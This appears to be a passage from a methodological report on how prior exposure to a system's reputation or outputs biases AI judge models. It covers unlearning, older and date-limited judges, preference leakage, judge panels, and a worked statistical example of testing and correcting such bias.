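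The third column gives the average gap, across questions, between each copy's probability for the right answer and the never-exposed copy's. Unlearning removed about half of the accuracy gained from exposure and lowered accuracy on the other half of the benchmark by almost nine points.

The corrected output has nearly the same accuracy as the never-exposed copy's, but the two still differ substantially on individual questions. Similarly, a corrected judge's average score could match a never-exposed copy's even if it scored some of A's transcripts too high and others too low, so researchers should compare the copies transcript by transcript.

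Sun and colleagues' method would not transfer easily to judges. It uses five exposed copies of a model that saw the data in different orders, because their confidence tends to vary more on memorised answers than on answers they can work out. The correction multiplies the right answer's probability by 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation across the copies. If σ is 0.2, a probability of 90% becomes 54%. But when a judge has learned a system's reputation, there is no answer key to show which score the exposure has inflated.

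When a never-exposed copy would cost too much to train, Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a version of the model saved before it was exposed to the material.

### More durable methods

Some unlearning methods are better at keeping deleted material forgotten after compression. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during unlearning and change only the layers that matter most for forgetting. After 4-bit compression, their models averaged 31.2 on questions about the deleted articles, slightly below the retrained model's 36.0. But they also lost substantial knowledge of the articles they should have kept, averaging 35.1 on those compared with the retrained model's 46.5.

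*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents an unlearning method whose effects it describes as "almost irreversible". The paper measures forgetting by having Gemini 2.5 Flash check whether the model still answers questions correctly. This tests recall, so even a permanent loss would not show that a judge's verdicts had changed.

A developer could also distill the unlearned judge by training a fresh model on its outputs. The new model should lack traces that no longer affect those outputs, but it would still copy any bias that remained in the verdicts. If the unwanted material entered only during fine-tuning, it would be simpler to return to the model saved before that stage and repeat the stage without the material.

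Exact unlearning is possible for some specially designed models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers from fixed, hand-designed features and a final layer calculated by formula. The formula uses the training examples only through sums, so deleting an example means subtracting its share and solving again. Further checks cover how the system tunes its settings and labels new images. All 2,400 test deletions matched full retraining, apart from rounding error, but the classifier was only 49% accurate on a standard ten-class image test. Using features from a large pretrained model raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee then did not cover the data used to train that model.

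A developer could build a judge by fitting a scoring formula to features from a language model. The developer could then remove the exact effect of a batch of biased example grades, but anything the language model had learned about A would stay in its weights.

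## Using a different judge or a panel of judges

If an evaluator can't remove what a judge has learned, they can use a different judge. Courts do something similar with a change of venue, but that is expensive and rare. Switching judge models is cheap, but the replacement must be both unexposed and competent.

### An older judge

The simplest alternative is a judge released before the claims appeared. If the first reports that system A cheats on tests came out in March 2026, a judge released in February can't have trained on them, although it may have trained on text about A's predecessors. The evaluator also has to control what the judge can look up. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) makes this point about financial forecasting, where an early cutoff protects a test only if the model that retrieves the documents has an early cutoff too.

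Older judges are usually worse, but how much worse depends on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on three public tests. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench (human preferences) | JudgeBench (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
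| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.440 | 0.633 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 |

A judge that is two years older is only slightly worse at predicting which answer people prefer, but it loses most of the ability to find the correct answer. The JudgeBench gap may be somewhat inflated, because Opus 4.6 could have trained on the test and GPT-4o had to find errors in answers it had written itself.

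Whether an unexposed but weaker judge is worth using also depends on how many verdicts the evaluator will average. If a judge's errors are a constant shift plus random noise, then over n transcripts:

average squared error = shift² + noise variance / n

Suppose a new judge scores A 0.7 points too low on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 points per transcript. An old judge has no such bias, but its random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On one transcript, the expected squared error is 0.74 for the new judge and 2.25 for the old one. When scores are averaged over 100 transcripts, it is 0.49 for the new judge and 0.02 for the old one. The old judge is more accurate once the average includes at least five transcripts. So an older judge may be good enough to compare two systems across a benchmark but a bad choice for grading one student's essay.

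This only works if the old judge's mistakes are random. If it can't recognise a subtle form of cheating, it will miss that cheating in every transcript, and more transcripts won't help.

### Models trained only on text up to a date

Researchers have also trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen date, mostly to study history or to test forecasts fairly. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931, which *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) calls one of the largest models of this kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model about half that size trained on text from before 1913, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

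None of these models should contain information about any AI system's reputation, but they also lack the knowledge to grade most AI output. When Levine and colleagues gave their historical models examples of Python programs, the models solved some new problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

Finance researchers have built models with more useful cutoffs. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIT-4B, a series with a version for each year from 2013 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with smaller models. Both followed ChronoGPT, introduced in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025). The table compares the 2024 versions with an ordinary model.

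| Model | Parameters | HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 43.9% | 52.5% |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 53.2% | 52.0% |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 72.2% | 54.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, no date limit | 4 billion | 76.0% | 81.8% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that excluding later text reduces performance very little. That is nearly true of HellaSwag but not of school science. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, Yan and colleagues report 23.7% for their 2024 model and 23.1% for the chat version of PIT-4B, which is no better than guessing. Ordinary models of about the same size as DatedGPT scored between 23% and 27%, so the low scores are probably due more to small size than to the date limit. Either way, these models can't check an exam answer or audit a leading system.

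Date limits on training data also let some later facts through. Talkie learned about the New Deal and the division of Germany after the Second World War, even though its makers filtered out anachronistic documents. Such facts can enter through a misdated book or a modern introduction to an old one.

Post-training can also give a model knowledge from after its cutoff, because modern models write much of the material that teaches it to follow instructions. Yan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro turn each year's documents into questions and answers, but kept only those made up of content from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words. Developers could use the same rule to train a large judge with a strict cutoff.

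### Why waiting makes exposure worse

A fixed AI judge is just as exposed after a year's delay because its weights don't change, whereas delaying a trial is meant to give jurors time to forget. Switching to the newest model for each round of testing can increase exposure, because the new judge may have trained on the original reports, a year of commentary about them, and other models' summaries of both.

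Yan and colleagues show that training on later text can change a model's assessment of the same passage. Their models labelled 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When each headline was labelled by a model with a training cutoff in the year before it appeared, a label one standard deviation more favourable went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the model with a 2024 cutoff labelled all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. The models had the same design, roughly the same amount of training text and similar general ability, so knowledge of what happened next is a likely reason for the improvement. The size of the effect varies, however, and in a similar task He and colleagues judged the bias to be modest.

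An evaluator should therefore save a copy of a good open judge before the claims spread. Companies withdraw commercial models, and *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had to use Gemini 2.0 in one experiment because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

Fresh cases are an alternative to an old judge. Documents written after a judge's release can't be in its training data, but they may be in its successor's. Wu and colleagues, who studied predictions of credit downgrades, give a test for this that an evaluator could repeat with each new judge:

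outcome = d₀ + d₁ × score + d₂ × P + d₃ × (score × P)

P is 1 for documents from before the judge's cutoff and 0 for later ones. If d₃ is positive, the judge's scores predict outcomes better for the older documents. This suggests that the judge remembers some of those outcomes, assuming they weren't easier to predict. For GPT-4o-mini, d₃ was close to zero. A judge with a 2026 cutoff might give a different result, since it could have trained on the company calls that came after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff.

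Fresh cases help with remembered answers and outcomes, but much less with reputation. A new transcript from system A still has A's name and style, which the judge already associates with A's reputation.

### When the system learned from the judge

A judge that has never read a word about A can still favour it if A's developer trained A on the judge's writing. Choosing an older judge may increase this risk, because developers have had longer to train on its outputs. Li and colleagues call the problem preference leakage. It can arise when the judge is related to the "generator", the model that wrote the training data, in any of these ways:

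- The judge and the generator are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further training or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three generators then judged these "students" against each other on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o and Gemini gave these verdicts:

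| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge thought its own student was better. The preference leakage score takes each student's win rate from its own teacher, measures how far that is above the student's average from both judges, and averages the two results:

GPT-4o's student: (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 19.9%

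Gemini's student: (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 = 16.9%

score = (19.9% + 16.9%) / 2 = 18.4%

The score shows that each judge favors its own student more than the other judge does, but not which judge is biased. AlpacaEval 2.0 has no ties, so a gain for one student is a loss for the other, and both lines start from the same 9.15-point difference. The score would be the same if GPT-4o were fair and Gemini caused the whole gap. When people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions, their choices suggested that Gemini was the most biased of the three judges and Llama the least.

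The closer the relation, the higher the score tended to be. These are averages over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions:

| Relation between judge and generator | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

Leakage isn't universal. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average leakage score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with students built on a larger Qwen model.

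Blinding is a weak defence here. When asked to recognise their students' answers, the judges did little better than chance, and sometimes worse, so a test that asks the judge to guess the author would not reveal the bias. Yet a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that the judges respond to a familiar style without identifying its source.

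Talkie is an example of a model that lacks prior exposure but is still related to the model it would judge. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score its answers during training and Claude Opus 4.6 as its partner in practice conversations. After this training, a smaller version spoke in listicles. A model trained this way has almost no information about events after 1930, but its neutrality as a judge of Claude would be questionable.

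### What averaging removes

Many evaluators use a panel of judges in the hope that different models make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average of n judges combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

variance of the mean = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding judges shrinks (1 − r)/n towards zero but leaves r untouched. With s² = 1:

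| Judges | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

At r = 0.4, a hundred judges are less reliable than three independent ones.

This formula covers only errors that vary from item to item. If every judge believes that A is dishonest and takes 0.7 points off all of A's work, the panel's average is 0.7 points too low whatever n is. The judges could still have r = 0 on A's transcripts, because a constant penalty does not affect the variance. If only three of nine judges hold the belief, the average falls by 0.23 points and the median may fall by less. A panel therefore reduces the bias from exposure only to the extent that some of its members are unexposed.

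### How independent judges are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one.

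The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But an evaluator without an answer key wouldn't know which member was best, so a panel may still be better than picking one at random.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their errors are more correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time on a general test of judging. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies barely helped, since the errors of leading judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40).

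The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But added independence is useful only when the extra judges are good enough to correct the others. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a harder safety test, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

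Shared errors also make results look too certain. In samples of 100 answer pairs, a test that counted each vote from ten judges as separate evidence found a significant difference 79% of the time. Counting each pair once reduced that to 52%. An evaluator should base statistical tests on the number of items, not the number of votes.

Judges may fail together simply because a question is hard. Kuai and colleagues' framework allows for this when it tests whether two models are dependent:

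1. Estimate a question's difficulty from how many of the other models fail it.
2. Estimate each model's chance of failing at that difficulty, pᵢ and pⱼ. If the two are independent, both fail with probability pᵢ × pⱼ.
3. Record 1 if both failed and 0 if not, subtract pᵢ × pⱼ, and multiply by the question's easiness, which is the share of other models that got it right.
4. Average the results over all questions, then simulate independent models to see how often chance produces an average that high.

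Suppose two models both fail a question that 90% of the others get right, and each had a 10% chance of failing. That adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89 to the total. If they both fail a question that only 10% of the others get right, and each had a 90% chance of failing, that adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.02. A companion index measures whether two models choose the same wrong option more often than expected from that option's general popularity.

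Kuai and colleagues found dependence between models in the same family, especially Llama, and between recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which come from different companies. When they used the indices to give dependent judges less weight in a panel of three, accuracy rose to 88.2%, from 84.7% with a simple majority vote, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%.

These studies measure whether judges make the same mistakes on questions with reference answers, not whether they share an opinion of a particular AI system. Two judges with unrelated errors on science questions could still share an opinion of A if they trained on the same news stories about it.

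### Debate among judges

Some evaluators have judge models discuss a case before deciding. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) compared single judges with debating ones and found that the first round of debate significantly amplified every type of bias tested, with little evidence that the biases declined in later rounds.

Jury research gives more mixed results. In Ruva and Guenther's experiment, deliberation spread bias to unexposed jurors, but in Ruva and Coy's, it made jurors who had read hostile stories more lenient. Reminders of reasonable doubt may explain that leniency, and a panel grading essays has no obvious equivalent to such reminders.

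The debate experiment did not vary what the judges had read about the thing they were judging, so it does not show whether an unexposed judge would correct an exposed one or adopt its view. Researchers could test this by copying the jury design, with some panels made up entirely of exposed copies of a judge and others split evenly between exposed and unexposed copies. Some bias would probably spread, because debate puts the exposed judge's arguments into the unexposed judge's prompt. A ban on mentioning A's reputation might not prevent this, since mock jurors passed on their bias mainly through slanted discussion of the evidence. An evaluator who wants a debate should at least record each judge's separate verdict first.

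### Human judges

People's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' do. Kohli's human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, while nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 by the same measure. However, the comparison favors people because the majority view of those same annotators defined the right answers, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

Human judges also get prior exposure from the news. Someone qualified to assess an AI agent's work on a large program has probably used several such agents and formed opinions about their makers. Still, an evaluator can recruit people who have never heard of A, as researchers did when they went to Boston to find mock jurors who didn't know about a New York case. This is easy for grading school essays but difficult for tasks that require a specialist.

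Human labelling is expensive, so it may be best to label only a small sample and use it to correct a model's verdicts. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 as the judge of models trained on its outputs (its "students"), using comparisons that people had already labelled. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student's answer more often than it wrongly preferred the rival's, by 17.8 percentage points. With an instruction to be impartial, the gap was 18.3 points. Adjusting each verdict by the bias found in similar held-out comparisons reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

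Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples per dataset to choose how a panel should combine its votes. On all eight sets of factual claims they tried, this method resulted in an ordinary majority vote, so the labels made no difference on those sets.

This kind of correction passes the human raters' beliefs on to the judge. If the raters see A's name and share the common opinion of A, the correction will pull the judge towards that opinion, so the raters need blinding as much as the model does.

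## Testing a judge before and after a remedy: a worked example

An evaluator wants to know which of two AI systems writes better programs. System A is famous and system B is almost unknown. Both have written programs for the same 300 newly devised tasks, and a judge model scores each program from 0 to 10 for how well it does what the task asks. With the systems' names attached, A averages 7.30 and B averages 7.00. The evaluator suspects that some of A's 0.30-point lead comes from its name. (This evaluation and its results are invented for illustration. The published findings cited along the way are real.)

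### What to write down first

Before testing the judge, the evaluator lists the knowledge the judge may not use: A's leaderboard rank, its reviews, reports of incidents, the size of its developer, and the fact that nobody has heard of B. The judge may use its knowledge of the programming language and of common bugs.

Some knowledge is harder to classify. Suppose the judge has learned that AI systems often mishandle time zones. It can fairly use this to check every program. But if it checks time zones only in A's programs because reviewers complained about A, it is using A's reputation.

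The evaluator also decides how much bias is tolerable and what happens to the verdict if the judge fails. Here the limit is 0.10 points in either direction, because a bias that small could explain at most a third of A's lead. Choosing the limit after seeing the results would make it easy to pick one that the judge passes.

### How many scores to collect

The evaluator runs a label swap, showing the judge each program with its author's true name, with the other system's name, with an invented name and with no name. The evaluator uses two invented names, each equally often on A's and B's programs.

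Popov planned the filename experiment with this formula:

N = kσ²(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / Δ²

- N is the number of scores behind each average in the comparison.
- σ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores when it grades the same text under the same label repeatedly. Popov's pilot gave 0.536.
- Δ is the smallest shift worth detecting, here 0.1 points.
- α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. At 5%, z₁₋α/₂ is 1.960.
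- β is the accepted risk of missing a shift of size Δ. At 10%, z₁₋β is 1.282.
- k is the sum of the squared weights of the averages. Comparing two labels on the same texts gives 1² + (−1)² = 2.

The evaluator wants to know how names change A's lead over B, which takes four averages: A's and B's scores under true names, and A's and B's scores under invented names. So k is 4:

N = 4 × 0.536² × (1.960 + 1.282)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,208

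That is just over four scores per program and label when spread over 300 tasks, so the evaluator collects five. Two systems, 300 tasks, four labels and five repetitions make 12,000 calls. Popov paid about $36 for almost as many calls, each of which returned a single number. Long programs or written reasoning would cost more.

Popov's σ came from a free model, and the judges in the main experiment were much more consistent. An evaluator should therefore run a small pilot on the actual judge.

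### The shift and its spread

| Label | A's programs | B's programs | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True names | 7.30 | 7.00 | +0.30 |
| Exchanged names | 6.80 | 7.50 | −0.70 |
| Invented names | 6.80 | 7.00 | −0.20 |
| No names | 6.95 | 7.15 | −0.20 |

B's programs score the same under B's real name as under an invented one, so the judge seems to have no bias against B in particular. Any unfamiliar name lowers a program's score by 0.15 points, while A's name raises it by 0.35. Invented names make a good baseline for the lead because they lower both systems' scores equally.

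For each task, the evaluator calculates:

shift = A's lead under true names − A's lead under invented names

The average is 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50 points. The exchanged names provide a check, because half the difference between +0.30 and −0.70 is also 0.50. Real results won't agree this closely. If the baselines differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should report both.

The shifts have a standard deviation of 1.00 across tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of:

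0.50 ± 1.96 × 1.00 / √300 = 0.39 to 0.61

Some of the spread is random noise in the judge's scores. With five repetitions, the noise contributes a variance of about 4 × 0.536² / 5 = 0.23. That leaves a variance of 0.77, or a standard deviation of 0.88, for real differences between tasks. If the real shifts follow a bell curve, A's name reduces A's lead on more than a quarter of the tasks, even though it helps A on average.

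Even unlimited repetitions would narrow the interval only from ±0.11 to ±0.10, so money is better spent on more tasks.

The interval applies to other tasks like these 300, provided the 300 are a fair sample. An interval for only these 300 tasks would be narrower. The US standards agency NIST warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting benchmarks may conflate different notions of performance, so the evaluator should say which kind of interval this is.

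### A reversed ranking

The shift is larger than A's lead, so removing it changes the winner. Under invented names, B leads by 0.20 points (95% interval 0.11 to 0.29). A's original lead looked secure, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.41, because the interval allows for random error but not for the judge's bias.

A real judge has made an error of this kind, though not because of prior exposure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval of 7.9 to 17.3. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them.

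### Two remedies

The evaluator first tries an instruction that tells the judge to ignore anything it knows about either system. A's average under its own name falls by 0.42 points, from 7.30 to 6.88. Its average under an invented name also falls, from 6.80 to 6.60, and B's scores fall by the same 0.20. The instruction has made the judge harsher in general, as an instruction did with students in Bornstein and colleagues' jury experiment, so only part of the 0.42-point drop is a reduction in bias.

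With the instruction, A leads by 0.08 under true names and trails by 0.20 under invented names. The remaining bias is therefore 0.28 points, so the instruction removed less than half of the original 0.50.

Next, the evaluator tries blinding the judge with a program that strips the labels and replaces any names inside the files. Repeating the label swap would now be pointless. If the blinding works, the copies with true and exchanged names will be identical, so the test will show no bias even if the judge recognises A's style.

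To look for bias from style, the evaluator has a third model rewrite all 600 programs in one plain style, then runs each rewrite to confirm that it behaves like the original. The judge scores the blinded originals and the blinded rewrites. A trails by 0.20 on the originals and by 0.23 on the rewrites, so the residual bias is 0.03.

This comparison only works if the rewriting hides the source, so the evaluator also asks the judge to guess who wrote the rewrites.

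### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the evaluator had tested the instruction on only 30 tasks and found the same residual bias of 0.28. The 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.65. Because the interval includes zero, the evaluator could truthfully report no statistically significant bias, even though the estimated bias is nearly as large as A's original lead. A smaller test is more likely to produce a nonsignificant result like this.

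A very large test can lead to the opposite mistake, treating a tiny effect as important because it is statistically significant. In Popov's experiment, a rival's name lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's scores by only 0.02 points, yet the effect was significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of what models can report about their own computation, makes the same point about its more than eleven thousand paired trials.

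An equivalence test checks whether the bias is small enough to tolerate. With the evaluator's limit of 0.10, it uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a bias of +0.10 or more and the other to rule out a bias of −0.10 or less. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the bias lies entirely between −0.10 and +0.10.

| Remedy | Residual bias | Spread across tasks | 90% interval | Inside ±0.10? |
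|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.41 to 0.59 | No |
| Instruction | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.19 to 0.37 | No |
| Blind | 0.03 | 0.60 | −0.03 to 0.09 | Yes |

The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the true bias is zero, is roughly:

tasks = ((1.645 + 1.282) × spread / margin)²

For the blind, this gives 308 tasks, slightly more than the evaluator's 300. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would give 223 tasks but only about a 60% chance of passing.

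The margin has to suit the decision. Xu and colleagues, who tested the "GPT-2" label, used a margin of 0.30 on a 5-point scale to check whether edited answers were as good as the originals. The same share of a 0-to-10 scale would be 0.75 points, two and a half times A's lead. When the evaluator chooses the margin also matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data and explains that such margins can rule out larger effects but can't establish equivalence.

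Few developers seem to meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found no numerical margin declared in advance for any of them. In 128 of 145 comparisons where the two models had identical accuracy, they answered different sets of questions correctly. Because averages can hide such differences, an evaluator should also report how much the residual bias varies between tasks.

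### Whether the judge can still judge

A judge that gives every program a 7 has no bias towards A, but it is useless. The evaluator therefore needs an accuracy test that doesn't depend on opinion. The evaluator takes 300 working programs, 150 from each system, plants a bug in a copy of each, and runs the copy to confirm that it fails. The judge should score the working version higher than the copy.

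The evaluator decides in advance to accept a loss of no more than 5 percentage points.

| Remedy | Working version scored higher | Change | Worst plausible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 of 300 (90%) | | |
| Instruction | 246 of 300 (82%) | −8 points | −11.5 points |
| Blind | 267 of 300 (89%) | −1 point | −3.5 points |

The blind passes, but the instruction fails. The last column gives the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval, which depends on how many individual verdicts changed. Under the blind, the judge got 12 pairs wrong that it had previously got right, and 9 right that it had previously got wrong.

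Instructions can make real judges worse at picking the better answer. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges pairs of identical answers, which should tie, and pairs in which one answer was better according to the benchmark. Under a stricter instruction, Qwen2.5-32B still never preferred one of two identical answers, but its success at picking the better answer fell from 82% to 59%. Most of the loss came from extra ties, which rose from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons. Two other judges lost less than three percentage points, so the loss has to be measured on the judge in use.

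A judge can also pass overall and still do badly in one area. Another judge in the study chose the benchmark's preferred answer in about 80% of comparisons under the strict instruction, but in only 38% of those that tested precise instruction-following. The evaluator should therefore break down the results by type of bug, and also by system, because Fiedler's judge was much less accurate on one model's answers.

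### Accept, correct or discard

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The bias interval is inside the margin, accuracy holds, and the lead would survive a bias as large as the margin | Accept the verdict |
| The bias is too large, but the evaluator has measured it on similar tasks, and accuracy holds | Correct the average, and widen its interval |
| The bias interval crosses the edge of the margin | Test more tasks before deciding |
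| The bias and accuracy are acceptable, but the lead would not survive | Report no clear winner |
| Accuracy fails, or the evaluator cannot measure the bias | Discard the verdict |

The blinded verdict narrowly passes. The lower end of the interval for B's lead is 0.11, so a bias of 0.10 would still leave B ahead by 0.01. The evaluator should discard the verdict reached under the instruction because the judge became too inaccurate.

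Correction is useful when blinding is impossible, for instance because the system's name appears throughout a long record of its actions. Suppose A again leads by 0.30 points on 300 further tasks of the same kind, all judged with names visible. Subtracting the earlier shift of 0.50 puts B ahead by 0.20. Because the lead and the shift are both uncertain, the interval widens to ±0.16, which gives B a lead of between 0.04 and 0.36. The correction applies only to the average, because the shift varies so much from task to task.

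A bad correction can increase a judge's error. When Fiedler corrected the biology scores on the assumption that the judge was equally accurate on both models, Gemma's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33.0. A method that used separate answers with known grades for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken their claims when a judge performs this poorly, rather than choose the correction that gives the most favourable result.

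### What to disclose

Standards for reporting on judge models are still developing. When NIST requested comments on draft guidance, due by March 31, 2026, it described consistent practices for AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list, with 45 questions that cover the judge's version, the date of access, the prompt, how scores are calculated and the evidence that they are valid. None covers the judge's knowledge cutoff or what it may have learned about the systems it grades.

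Other guidance concentrates on validation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample, checking the grader for bias, and documenting each change made while refining the test. Norman and colleagues propose a five-step minimum that includes swapping the order of answers and repeating each run at least three times, but does not include changing the names. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that also covers human raters' conflicts of interest.

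An evaluator could follow any of these and never discover that A's name was worth half a point. A report on a judge that may have prior exposure should also disclose:

- the judge's release date and stated knowledge cutoff, and whether it could search the web
- any link between the judge and a tested system, such as a shared developer or training on the judge's outputs
- the knowledge ruled inadmissible, the bias margin and the decision rule, with the date of each
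- the exact prompts and labels, and what the blind removed
- the leads under true, exchanged, invented and absent names
- the average shift, its spread across tasks, its interval, and the numbers of tasks and repetitions
- the residual bias and accuracy after every remedy tried, including those that failed
- how often the judge could guess the source after blinding
- the individual scores, so that others can repeat the calculations
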